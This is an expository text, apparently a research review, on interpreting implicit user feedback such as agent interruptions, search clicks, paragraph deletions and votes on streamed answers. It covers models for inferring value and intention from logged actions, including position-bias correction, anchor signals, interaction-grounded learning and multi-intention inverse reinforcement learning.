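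People using an agent can also stop it while it is working. Baumann and colleagues found that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted it in 4.5 percent of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. In one session, a user asked for changes to a project's README, the file that describes the project, and the agent began installing software instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word, which makes it fairly clear that they interrupted because the agent wasn't doing what they had asked.

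Other interruptions came before the agent had changed anything. Claude Code can write a plan before carrying it out. The switch from planning to carrying out the plan made up 0.1 percent of all the agents' actions, but it was the last action in 14.7 percent of interrupted turns. Users who stop an agent there may dislike the plan, or they may like most of it and want to add something while changes are still easy to make.

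We can't determine what interruptions mean from SWE-chat's ratings of how successful the interrupted sessions were, because a language model produced those ratings and was instructed to treat an abrupt ending as a bad sign and weigh it heavily. If a user stops an agent because it has already found the bug and they can fix it themselves, the model could easily score that session as a failure.

Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often but also give it more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that interruptions rose from about 5 percent among new users to 9 percent among experienced ones. New users let Claude Code act without their approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and this share increased with experience.

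A change in how people supervise the agent could explain both trends. People who approve every action can refuse one that looks wrong, so they have less need to interrupt than people who let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. If so, experienced users' higher interruption rate doesn't mean they are less satisfied, and a system that learned from interruptions would need to account for whether the user had been approving each action.

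Longer turns could also produce the increase. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that a message from a novice typically set off about 5 actions, while one from an expert set off about 12. Suppose every user has a 1 percent chance of interrupting after each action. The chance of an interruption somewhere in the turn would then be:

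Novice: 1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9 percent

Expert: 1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11.4 percent

Experts would interrupt more than twice as many turns without being any more likely to object to a given action. This is only an illustration, because this analysis measured how well people understood the task, while the interruption figures concern how much they had used Claude Code. But it suggests that analysts should count interruptions per action as well as per turn.

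Frequent corrections don't necessarily mean that a session is going badly, since they may come from an expert in a productive session. Anthropic found verified success, meaning success backed by evidence such as passing tests, in 15 percent of sessions with novices and 28 to 33 percent of sessions with more expert users. It identified experts partly by whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them.

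Novices abandoned 19 percent of the sessions that ran into trouble, while other users abandoned 5 to 7 percent. Anthropic counted a session as abandoned if it failed without producing any code, so these figures don't include people who left because they had what they needed. The difference suggests that giving up depends partly on a user's ability to correct the agent. An improved version of an agent could therefore have a higher abandonment rate if it attracted more novices.

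### Clues that separate the motives

The table lists the main motives behind each action and the clues a system could use to tell them apart. Researchers have measured a few of these clues, such as the higher rate of editing when people accept code before checking it. Most of the others are inferences from the cases above, so a designer would need to test them before relying on them.

| Action | Motive | Accompanying evidence |
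|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a suggestion | It is wrong, or differs from what they had in mind | They stop to read it, then write something else that does the same job |
| Rejecting a suggestion | They never considered it | They type straight on, or are in the middle of writing a comment |
| Accepting a suggestion | They approve of it | They read it first and leave it unchanged |
| Accepting a suggestion | They want to check it later | They accept several lines in quick succession, then stop to read or edit them |
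| Accepting a suggestion | They want a starting point | They asked for it in a comment, and they keep the structure but replace the contents |
| Deleting code | It is faulty | A test has just failed, or the replacement does the same job |
| Deleting code | Their plans have changed | Their next request has a different goal, or they delete related code too |
| Deleting code | They are moving it | Similar code appears in another file |
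| Deleting code | It has served its purpose | It was a temporary test or an instruction to the assistant, and the task is complete |
| Asking for another version | They dislike the first | They point out an error or add instructions, and don't return to the first version |
| Asking for another version | They want to compare | They open several versions, then return to an earlier one or combine parts of them |
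| Interrupting an agent | It is doing the wrong thing | They repeat or correct their request |
| Interrupting an agent | They want to adjust the plan | They stop it before it changes any files, then add a detail |
| Giving up on a session | They can't get the agent back on course | They are new to the subject, and several attempts have failed |

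## Recording what the user saw and could have done

Most of the clues in that table are lost unless the software records them as they happen. A log entry for a deleted paragraph might contain only the time and the paragraph's number. To interpret the deletion, a designer would also need to know what else was on the screen and in what order, whether the user had probably read the paragraph, and how quickly it had appeared. The designer would also need to know what the user could have done instead, and what the user did just before and after.

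### The chance of being seen

People click the top search result more often than the one below it. It may be a better result, or it may simply be the one they saw. Search researchers separate these possibilities with the examination model:

P(click) = P(the user looks at the result) × P(a user who looks at it finds it attractive)

In the basic version, the chance that someone looks at a result depends only on its position, and its attractiveness depends only on the result and the search. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, point out that a search engine observes clicks but neither factor. If nobody clicks a result, people may have looked at it and rejected it, or never looked at it.

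Suppose a search engine ranks result A first and result B second, and in 1,000 searches A gets 270 clicks and B gets 200. The table gives two explanations that fit these invented figures equally well.

| Explanation | Result | Users who look | Share of those who click | Clicks | Clicks if A and B swap places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is better, but few people look at second place | A | 900 | 30% | 270 | 120 |
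| | B | 400 | 50% | 200 | 450 |
| A is better, and most people look at both | A | 900 | 30% | 270 | 240 |
| | B | 800 | 25% | 200 | 225 |

An engine that ranked by clicks would leave A on top in both cases. If B is the better result, it would stay in second place, where it would keep getting fewer clicks than A.

Swapping the results in some searches shows which explanation is right. If A's clicks fall from 270 to 120 when it moves to second place, second place gets only 44 percent of the attention that first place does. B would then get about 450 clicks at the top, which is its 200 clicks divided by 0.44. The swap can't show how many people looked at a result, because if 90 percent look and 30 percent of those click, the result gets as many clicks as if 45 percent look and 60 percent of those click. But the ratios are enough to rank the results.

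The swaps have to be random. If the engine moved B up only when the wording of a search suggested that people wanted B, the extra clicks might be due to those searches rather than the higher position. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) therefore moves results from lower ranks to the top at random. This gives some users worse results, so Agarwal and colleagues look for swaps that have already happened. Companies often test several ranking systems at once, and one system may rank a page second where another ranks it fifth. This works as long as the choice of system has nothing to do with the search. The log must also record how often each system would have put the page in each position, so that analysts can correct for differences in those odds.

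Two positions can be compared even if no result has appeared in both. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, explain that if one result has appeared in both first and second place, and another in both second and third, we can compare first place with third. But if no result ever moves between the top five places and the bottom five, we can't compare the two groups, even with unlimited clicks. Similar results in different positions can sometimes replace swaps, provided the model gives similar results similar scores. In simulations in the paper's extended abstract, a model that scored results by their features recovered the effect of position from a ranking that never changed, while a model with a separate score for each result did not. However, when a model's assumptions about how people click were wrong, its errors grew as the rankings became less random.

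### Eye movements and expected clicks

Much of this work goes back to *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005). The researchers tracked the eye movements of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but clicked the first far more often.

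In a follow-up with 16 more students, some saw Google's top two results in reverse order without knowing it. Judges separately rated how relevant the results were. When the judges preferred the result in first place, these students clicked only the first result in 15 cases and only the second in one. When the judges preferred the result in second place, the students still clicked only the first result in 10 cases and only the second in 7. Relevance clearly influenced them, but so did position, apparently because they trusted Google to put the best result on top.

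This trust is a problem for the basic examination model, since the students had looked at both results. Position seems to affect both whether people look at a result and how attractive they find it. A random swap measures the two effects together. It still gives the right order if a higher position boosts every result in the same proportion, but the 44 percent in the example would no longer measure attention alone.

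Other students saw the whole page of results in reverse order, and the results they clicked were less relevant on average. A click therefore means something like "better than the others here". Joachims and colleagues suggested reading clicks as comparisons. If someone clicks the third result but not the second, they probably saw the second on the way down and preferred the third. Preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges 80.8 percent of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5 percent of the time.

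They also tried assuming that people prefer a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it. This agreed with the judges more often, 84.1 percent of the time. But because Google's order was already fairly good, the assumption would have agreed with them 62.4 percent of the time even if users had always clicked the top result without reading anything.

Agichtein, Brill and colleagues (2006), in *Learning User Interaction Models for Predicting Web Search Result Preferences*, tested these ideas outside the laboratory, on more than 120,000 searches from a major search engine. There, the rule about skipped results agreed with human raters only 63 percent of the time. They proposed comparing each result with what is normal for its position:

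Evidence of relevance = observed click rate − average click rate at that position

Suppose users click the top result in 50 percent of searches on average, and the second result in 20 percent. After subtracting these averages, a top result clicked in 40 percent of searches scores −10 and a second result clicked in 30 percent scores +10, so the second result scores higher despite getting fewer clicks. The best of the rules that Agichtein and colleagues built on this idea matched the raters' judgments 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for an extended version of the older rule that covered as many pairs of results. They acknowledge that the correction is rough. Search engines usually put good results at the top, so the average for first place partly reflects quality, and subtracting it removes some of the evidence that top results are good.

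The same reasoning applies to a long response from an assistant. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users read the opening paragraph and 180 delete it, while 300 read as far as the closing paragraph and 120 delete it. The opening paragraph has more deletions, but only 20 percent of its readers deleted it, compared with 40 percent for the closing one. An assistant can't shuffle the paragraphs of an argument to measure the effect of position, though it could vary the order of a list of suggested titles. It can also log which paragraphs appeared on the screen and for how long. These logs don't prove that a user read a paragraph, but if it never appeared on the screen, the fact that the user kept it isn't evidence that they liked it.

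### Every action as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a single way to interpret all kinds of feedback, not just clicks and deletions. It describes a person giving feedback to a robot. The designer first lists the options the person was choosing from (the option set), then works out what the robot would do under each one. Using the noisy-rational formula, the robot assumes that the person was more likely to choose an option with a better outcome.

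For example, a person who can switch off a robot can either press the switch, which keeps the robot where it is, or do nothing, which lets it carry on with its plan. Pressing the switch therefore shows that they would rather the robot stop there than finish what it was doing.

| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Picking one of two demonstrations | Either demonstration | The two behaviours |
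| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping now and carrying on |
| Praise or punishment | Either response | What the robot did and what the person expected |
| An instruction | Any other instruction | The behaviours that fit each instruction |
| How people left a room | Any other state they could have left it in | The past behaviour that would lead to each state |

Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish according to their expectations, so punishment suggests that a robot did worse than expected, not that it did badly in absolute terms. A thumbs-down from someone used to excellent answers may likewise be weaker evidence that the answer was bad. The meaning of an instruction also depends on what the person left unsaid. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would presumably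 have said so.

People also choose which kind of feedback to give. If someone switches a robot off instead of correcting it or telling it what to do, that suggests stopping it was the better remedy. A user who deletes a paragraph could have edited it or asked the assistant to fix it. Choosing to delete it is some evidence that they thought it wasn't worth fixing, but they may just have found deleting quicker.

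This method depends on knowing which options the person chose from. These are obvious when the person chooses between two demonstrations shown side by side, but usually the designer has to guess what else the person considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead the robot to infer the wrong reward.

### Options the user never noticed

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, and the other is cheaper, plainer and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

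Software hides good options in the same way. Suppose an assistant has a "Shorten" command in a menu, and a user deletes a long paragraph. The user may dislike the content or may only think that the paragraph is too long, and before the deletion the two are equally likely. Suppose users who dislike the content delete such paragraphs 80 percent of the time. Users who only mind the length delete 10 percent of them if they know about "Shorten" and 60 percent if they don't. Then:

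User knows about "Shorten": P(dislikes content, given deleted) = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10) ≈ 0.89

User doesn't know: P(dislikes content, given deleted) = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.60) ≈ 0.57

These figures are invented, but they show that a wrong assumption about one menu item can lead the system to rate the content as almost certainly bad on little evidence.

Freedman and colleagues used simulations to compare different kinds of wrong guess about a person's options. A simulated person showed a robot the best route they could across a small grid containing lava, and the robot tried to infer what the person wanted. The table shows the average reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative figure means the wrong guess happened to help.

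| Was the best route open to the person? | The robot's mistake | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out routes the person had | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds routes the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds routes the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so a wrong guess often made no difference to what the robot did. The large average in the bottom row comes from a few very large losses. In one case, the person had only two bad routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of possible routes left out the one the person had rejected and included several shorter routes with less lava that the person couldn't have taken. The chosen route was therefore the worst on the list, and the robot concluded that the person wanted to walk a long way through lava.

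Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure should assume too many options rather than too few, because a longer list is more likely to include something worse than what the person chose. But the robot in the peanut example assumed too many options and still went wrong, because the only alternative on its list was better than what the shopper bought. Adding a worse one, such as a half-empty pack at the same high price, would have reduced the error. It would be better still to find out which packs the shopper had noticed.

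A company can often record what users saw and could have done in its own software. It can log which commands were visible, which were inside a closed menu, and which this user has used before. Someone who used "Shorten" yesterday almost certainly knows it exists. User actions that the system had treated as impossible are also worth flagging, because they prove that its list of options was incomplete. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot fall back on a safe default behaviour when this happens.

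### How the answer arrived

Even a direct vote between two answers can depend on something other than their content. Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied what happened when a public website sometimes displayed an answer almost at once instead.

The site, compar:IA, belongs to the French government. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models side by side, and can vote for one or call it a tie. In March 2026 the site began saving answers to reduce its costs. When a visitor entered an opening prompt that a model had recently answered, the site randomly either requested a fresh answer from the model or replayed a saved one. The developers meant replays to look like normal streaming, but a software bug shortened the pauses. The median replay took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared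 with 4.3 seconds for fresh answers to the same set of prompts.

Replayed answers won 22 percent of the 474 decisive votes between a replayed answer and a fresh one. Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt and found that replaying an answer reduced its chance of winning a decisive vote by about 26 percentage points.

This happens even when the text is identical. The researchers had decisive votes on 265 saved answers that were both streamed and replayed with exactly the same words. On average, these answers won 57 percent of those votes when streamed and 29 percent when replayed. Visitors could also label their votes, and they were about 12 percentage points more likely to call the replayed version superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. A company that took these labels literally would try to correct errors that weren't in the text.

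Part of the penalty seems to come from the contrast with a neighbouring answer that was still appearing. When both answers were fresh, the thumbs-up rate was 5.6 percent. The rate for a replayed answer was 3.0 points lower when the other answer was fresh, and 1.4 points lower when both were replays. People may have assumed that less work went into an instant answer, or may have found streamed text easier to follow. The data don't show which explanation is right. The experiment covered only prompts that people had asked repeatedly, many of them short questions such as the capital of a country, so the effect may differ for longer and more personal requests.

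Among streamed answers, Chen and colleagues found no sign that slower ones won more votes. But each doubling of the wait made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23 percent. So a user who leaves after one answer may have got what they needed (good abandonment) or may have grown tired of waiting.

A log of an assistant's answers should include when the text began to appear, how fast it appeared, and whether it came from a cache. Otherwise, a change to the servers could be mistaken for a change in the quality of the writing.

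### What happened before and after

Agichtein and colleagues also recorded what people did after a click, such as how long they stayed on the page and how many words their next search shared with the last one. They trained a program on these records, along with clicks and the wording of searches and results. It identified 43 percent of the raters' preferences, and 67 percent of its predictions were correct. Their best rule based only on clicks never found more than 14 percent of the preferences. Some of this improvement came from training the program on clicks instead of writing rules by hand. But when they tested each kind of evidence separately, the records of what people did after a click gave the most accurate predictions.

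Some logging rules discard this kind of evidence before anyone can use it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source project that trains a code-completion model on programmers' reactions. The team modified Continue, a free coding assistant, so that it reports a suggestion as accepted when the programmer presses Tab. If the programmer makes any other edit, or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, it reports the suggestion as rejected. RLinf calls accepting or rejecting "a clear reinforcement signal", but, as with Copilot, a programmer who types past a suggestion without reading it appears to have rejected it. Some other events look like rejections too:

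| What the programmer did | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Was still reading it after ten seconds | The editor still in use, with no typing |
| Left to answer the phone | No activity in any window for several minutes |
| Typed the suggested code by hand | New code that matches the suggestion |

Phone calls interrupt good and bad suggestions alike, so they mostly add noise. Reading time is a more serious problem because longer suggestions take longer to read. At one line a second, a programmer would still be reading a 15-line suggestion when the log recorded a rejection. The rule would therefore count long suggestions as rejected more often than short ones of the same quality, and a model trained on those labels would probably learn to write less.

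RLinf hasn't yet shown how much this matters in practice. The team didn't have enough real users, so it had another language model score the suggestions from 0 to 10. Training raised the average score from 4.5 to 6.9, but this result involved no programmers and no ten-second limit.

The simplest remedy is to record the events themselves, including when the suggestion appeared, each keystroke that followed, and when the programmer switched windows. The designer can then decide what counts as a rejection and leave unclear cases unlabelled. If programmers turn out to need 20 seconds to read a long suggestion, the designer can apply a new rule to the old events. If the log contained only "accepted" and "rejected", the designer would have to collect new data.

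## Separating motives with a statistical model

Even with a complete log, someone has to decide how much each event should count. Recommender systems usually add up predicted actions using fixed weights, which engineers choose largely by trial and error. Bayes' rule would give a better answer if we knew how often users delete paragraphs they like and how often they delete paragraphs they dislike. But a company can't count these cases directly, because its log doesn't show which paragraphs users liked.

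A latent-variable model instead estimates what the log doesn't record. The designer specifies how a hidden variable, such as whether the user liked the paragraph or what they were trying to achieve, affects the logged actions. A program then looks for the values that best fit the log. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the log alone can't determine these values, so every such model relies on at least one assumption from outside the log.

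### Calibrating other actions against one button

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, built a model of this kind for Twitter notifications about tweets that an algorithm had picked for the user. The hidden quantity, V, is 1 if the user values the tweet and 0 if they don't. The model calculates the probability that V is 1, given everything the user did. Twitter could then rank tweets by this probability instead of by a weighted sum.

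The outside assumption concerns an anchor signal, an action whose meaning the designer knows well enough to calibrate the other actions. Twitter let users mark a notification "See less often", and the researchers assumed that nobody does this to a tweet they value. Favouriting a tweet is less reliable as a positive anchor because people also do it to bookmark something or to end a conversation.

The method is easiest to follow if we suppose that only V affects whether someone marks a post. The figures here are invented. Users value half of all posts and mark 2 percent of them. They never mark a post they value, so they must mark 4 percent of the posts they don't value. This tells us how many unvalued posts there are behind each mark:

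Share valued = 1 − (marking rate for these posts) / (marking rate for unvalued posts)

| What the user did | Posts | Marks | Unvalued posts (marks ÷ 0.04) | Share valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replied | 1,000 | 10 | 250 | 75% |
| Only clicked | 1,000 | 24 | 600 | 40% |

Nobody had to decide in advance what a reply means. Users leave 96 percent of unvalued posts unmarked, but this doesn't matter as long as they are equally likely to mark an unvalued post whether they replied to it or only clicked. The method needs a lot of data, though. Ten marks could easily have been seven or thirteen by chance, which would change the estimated share of valued replies to about 83 or 68 percent. Twitter had millions of users, but a small company with a few hundred ratings would struggle to calibrate a dozen actions this way.

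A slightly unreliable anchor causes only small errors. People may press "See less often" on a tweet they liked because they want fewer notifications. If they valued a tenth of the posts they marked, the correct shares in the example would be 81 and 38 percent instead of 75 and 40.

### The three assumptions behind the anchor

In practice, V isn't the only thing that affects marking. Twitter users could only mark a notification in the app's notifications tab, and they were more likely to do so after reading the tweet. Milli and colleagues therefore drew a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. V affects every action except looking at the notifications tab, which people do for many reasons. Four things affect marking: V, looking at the tab, clicking on the notification there, and opening it from the phone's home screen. The method then requires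 three assumptions about the anchor:

1. Whatever else a user did, they mark valued and unvalued tweets at different rates.
2. Marking a tweet doesn't affect any other action. This is plausible because it is usually the last thing people do with a tweet.
3. A mark is equally strong evidence about value whatever the user did beforehand, such as clicking first.

To see why these are enough, consider the tweets that users replied to. The log shows how many of these they marked and how many they didn't. We want to know how many they valued and how many they didn't. The two pairs of numbers are related:

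Marked = valued × (marking rate if valued) + unvalued × (marking rate if unvalued)

Not marked = valued × (1 − marking rate if valued) + unvalued × (1 − marking rate if unvalued)

If we know the marking rates, these are two equations with two unknowns. They have a single solution as long as the two rates differ, which is the first assumption. The second assumption means that the rates depend only on V and the few actions that lead up to marking, so we don't need a separate rate for every combination of replies, retweets and other actions. The third assumption lets us calculate the rates. If users value none of the tweets they mark, they also value none of the ones they click and then mark. Dividing the number of tweets that users clicked and then marked by the number of unvalued tweets they clicked gives the marking rate for unvalued tweets that were clicked.

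However, the log doesn't show how many tweets users clicked but didn't value. To estimate this, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the algorithm's. Suppose users clicked 2 percent of the random notifications and 4 percent of the algorithm's. Under that assumption, they click 2 percent of unvalued tweets and 6 percent of valued ones, since an equal mix of the two gives 4 percent. But if users actually valued 20 percent of the random notifications, the same data would imply click rates of 0.7 and 7.3 percent, making a click 11 times as likely on a valued tweet as on an unvalued one, instead of 3 times.

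This seems the weakest part of the method. The researchers call it a heuristic and warn that an algorithm designed to attract clicks may get more of them without choosing tweets that people value more. The model would then attribute some of those extra clicks to value, even though it was meant to separate the two.

The designers also had to choose a prior, the assumed share of tweets that users value, before taking their actions into account. They used one half and argued that the choice hardly matters because it only rescales the results. In the simplified example, a prior of 80 percent would raise the share of valued posts to 90 percent for replies and 76 percent for clicks, so replies would still rank higher. A system that only ranks tweets can therefore use a wrong prior, but the prior matters for a system that sends a notification only when the user will probably value it, because the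 change raises the estimate for clicks from below 50 percent to above it.

### What the model learned on Twitter

The researchers fitted three versions of the model to three days of notifications. The table shows the estimated probability that a user valued a tweet, given each action by itself. A negative probability is impossible, and it indicates that some of the model's assumptions are wrong. (The researchers replaced these figures with zero in their main results.)

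| What the user did | All actions independent, given V | Clicking and opening don't affect marking | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opted out of notifications | −99.74 | −0.93 | −0.07 |
| Clicked | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opened from the home screen | −0.37 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watched the video | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favourited | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
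| Stayed on the tweet for over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Quoted it in a tweet of their own | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first version leaves out that people have to open a tweet before they can reply to it. The second includes this, but it puts the probability that a user values a clicked tweet below the starting 50 percent. The researchers found that people tended to open a tweet before marking it, probably to see what it was. Clicked tweets therefore had many marks partly because the users had learned enough to judge them. Adding this link between clicking and marking produced the full model.

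The full model also learned how actions combine. Spending a long time in the app gave a probability of 0.91 if the user had opened the notification from the home screen, but only 0.64 if they had clicked on it in the notifications tab. This makes sense because people in the tab were already using the app. A weighted sum would give the extra time the same weight in both cases.

Milli and colleagues didn't judge the model by whether it increased engagement, because they had designed it to measure something else. They turned to a handbook on educational and psychological testing, which lists five kinds of evidence that a measurement is valid:

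- The available actions are rich enough to capture what the designer means by value.
- People act for the reasons the model assumes, which researchers can check by interviewing them.
- The results fit together as expected, with a favourite counting for more than a click.
- The results agree with other measures, such as surveys.
- Using the measurement has good consequences. For example, fewer people complain or leave.

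They tested only the third. The full model passed because every action except opting out raised the probability above 50 percent. But they had revised the model after an earlier version failed this test, so passing is weak evidence. Asking users which tweets they valued, as the later audit of Twitter's timeline did, would have been a more convincing test.

The figure for replies is particularly doubtful because, as Epstein and colleagues suggest, people often reply to argue. The full model includes an effect of clicking on marking, but no effect of replying on marking. Someone who has just argued with a stranger may feel no need to press "See less often", or may want to see what the stranger says next.

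In the simplified example, suppose users mark only 2 percent of the unvalued posts they reply to and 6 percent of those they only click. The marking rates of 1 and 2.4 percent would then mean that users value 50 percent of the posts they reply to and 60 percent of those they only click. Clicks would now rank above replies, so this mistake, unlike a wrong prior, can change the ranking.

A single V also can't show whether a user deleted a paragraph because of its content or its tone. That would require a second hidden quantity and a second anchor, perhaps a "Make this more formal" command.

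### Learning what each user's feedback means

The Twitter model gives a reply the same meaning for everyone. In 2021, Xie and colleagues introduced interaction-grounded learning, a way to learn what feedback means without labels. They also assumed that everyone expresses satisfaction in the same way. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) lets the meaning of feedback differ between users.

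The method estimates which item a user saw from how the user reacted. Suppose a service shows someone one of ten pictures at random, so each has a 10 percent chance of being shown. If the person scrolls past nearly everything, a scroll is little help in working out which picture they saw. But if they save a picture of a heron and almost nothing else, then when they save a picture, they were very likely looking at the heron. The save must therefore reflect a strong reaction.

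The rule for detecting such reactions assumes that users are indifferent more than half the time. Learning that someone was indifferent can then at most double the chance of any one picture, from 10 to 20 percent:

P(this picture, given indifferent) = 0.10 × P(indifferent to this picture) / P(indifferent overall) < 0.10 × 1 / 0.5 = 0.20

If a reaction raises the chance that a particular picture was on the screen above 20 percent, the system infers that the person wasn't indifferent to that picture. This filters out motives that have nothing to do with the item. Someone whose bus arrives closes the app whichever picture is on the screen, so closing it doesn't help identify the picture, and the system ignores that reaction.

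The rule can't distinguish love from hatred, since both depend on the picture. So the system also needs a "definitely negative" signal, such as a dislike button, which satisfied users never press and dissatisfied users press at least occasionally. This signal serves a similar purpose to the anchor on Twitter.

An earlier workshop paper by Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, tested this with simulated users who could like, dislike, click, skip or do nothing. Dissatisfied users skipped 80 percent of the time and pressed "dislike" the other 20 percent. The system was given only the meaning of a dislike, but it inferred that skips were negative too. A version with only two user states, satisfied and not satisfied, treated any strong reaction as a success, so it alternated between pleasing users and annoying them.

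The simulation made the task easier by having each signal come from only one state, so a skip always meant dissatisfaction. The method also assumes that each real user always means the same thing by a given signal, although different users can mean different things by it. A person who deletes some paragraphs because they are bad and others to meet a page limit breaks this assumption. The method therefore handles differences between users better than it handles one user with several motives.

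Maghakian and colleagues also simulated readers of five American news outlets, using Facebook reactions from 2016. They compared their system with two based on objectives Facebook had reportedly used, one maximising emoji reactions and the other comments. Maximising comments increased dissatisfaction among readers of three outlets, while the new system did about equally well for all five. However, the researchers themselves decided which posts counted as satisfying, and they treated "angry" reactions as definitely negative. A reader may press "angry" because of the event reported and still be glad to have read about it.

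The paper's most realistic test used data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. Compared with the company's own hand-built reward, the two-state version got 34 percent more dislikes. The three-state version got 7 percent more clicks, 3 percent more likes and 7 percent more dislikes, all within the margin of error. It is therefore more accurate to say that the three-state version matched the hand-built reward than that it outperformed it, as the paper's discussion claims. Matching it is still useful because nobody had to tune the weights. In a separate comparison, the three-state version got far fewer dislikes than a system trained only to attract clicks.

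*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) gave the first mathematical guarantees for feedback that differs between users. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) extended these guarantees in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* to conversations with several turns, where the user reacts only at the end. They prove that the average shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks towards zero as the system has more conversations. In a test on about 3,700 restaurant and film bookings, the system asked a clarifying question and then made a booking. Its average reward reached 0.95 out of 1.

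This proof assumes that users react only to the outcome, not to how the assistant reached it. People who have answered six tedious questions may complain even if the booking is right. The designer also has to supply the value of any situation where every response is equally bad, such as when the assistant can only say that it doesn't know. Users react the same way whatever the assistant does there, so their feedback can't show how bad the situation is.

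### Sorting behaviour by intention

The methods so far estimate whether a user was pleased, but inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can be used to infer what the user was trying to do. Ordinary IRL assumes one reward function, but the user who deletes paragraphs may want a shorter report on Monday and a more formal one on Tuesday. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) treats the intention behind each sequence of actions as a latent variable.

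Their procedure alternates between two calculations, because each would be easy if we knew the answer to the other:

1. Choose the number of intentions, and give each a random reward function.
2. For each sequence, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that it came from each intention. This depends on how well the intention's reward function explains the actions and how common the intention is.
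3. Re-estimate each reward function using all the sequences, weighted by these probabilities. Update how common each intention is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually until the results stop changing much.

Suppose the procedure has found two equally common intentions, shortening a report and making it more formal. In one session, the user deletes two long, formal paragraphs and keeps a short, chatty one. In this invented example, someone who wants a shorter report would take these actions with probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.448. For someone who wants a more formal report, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.012. The user is therefore 97 percent likely to have wanted a shorter report.

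In another session, the user deletes one long, chatty paragraph, which both intentions explain equally well. The procedure counts this as half a session for each. If it later estimates that 70 percent of sessions are about length, it changes the split to 70 percent for length and 30 percent for the other intention.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried this on 12 paths across a small grid with puddles, five from a simulated walker who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The procedure sorted the clear cases correctly and divided the ambiguous ones between the two. It had been set to allow for five intentions, and it returned two distinct ways of walking plus three copies. The extra intentions did no harm here, but an analyst who didn't know there were only two walkers might have invented an explanation for each of the five.

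Allowing too few motives is worse than allowing too many. In a driving simulation, a person imitated four kinds of driver, including a careful one and one who hit every car. Treating all the driving as one driver's gave worse results than first sorting it by kind. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) simulates a walker who sets out for a destination but sometimes gives up and goes home. A model with one intention learned a blend of the two goals that was closer to the goal of reaching the destination. If a user sometimes wants brevity and sometimes wants detail, a model that blends the two might similarly recommend a medium-length answer that the user never wants.

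The procedure can fail even with the right number of reward functions. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim tested it on a simulated highway with three kinds of driver. The loss in the table is how much worse someone would do, by the driver's own standards, if they acted on the inferred reward function.

| Method | Intentions found, on average | Average loss |
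|---|---|---|
| Alternating procedure, up to 3 intentions | 2.2 | 4.53 |
| Alternating procedure, up to 6 intentions | 3.1 | 0.89 |
| Separate IRL for each sequence | Not applicable | 0.52 |
| Choi and Kim's method, number not fixed | 3.1 to 3.3 | 0.35 to 0.36 |

When limited to three intentions, the correct number, the procedure often merged two of the drivers. It starts from random guesses and can settle on an answer that no small adjustment would improve. Allowing extra intentions presumably makes this easier to avoid. On this task, analysing each sequence separately worked better than either version of the procedure.

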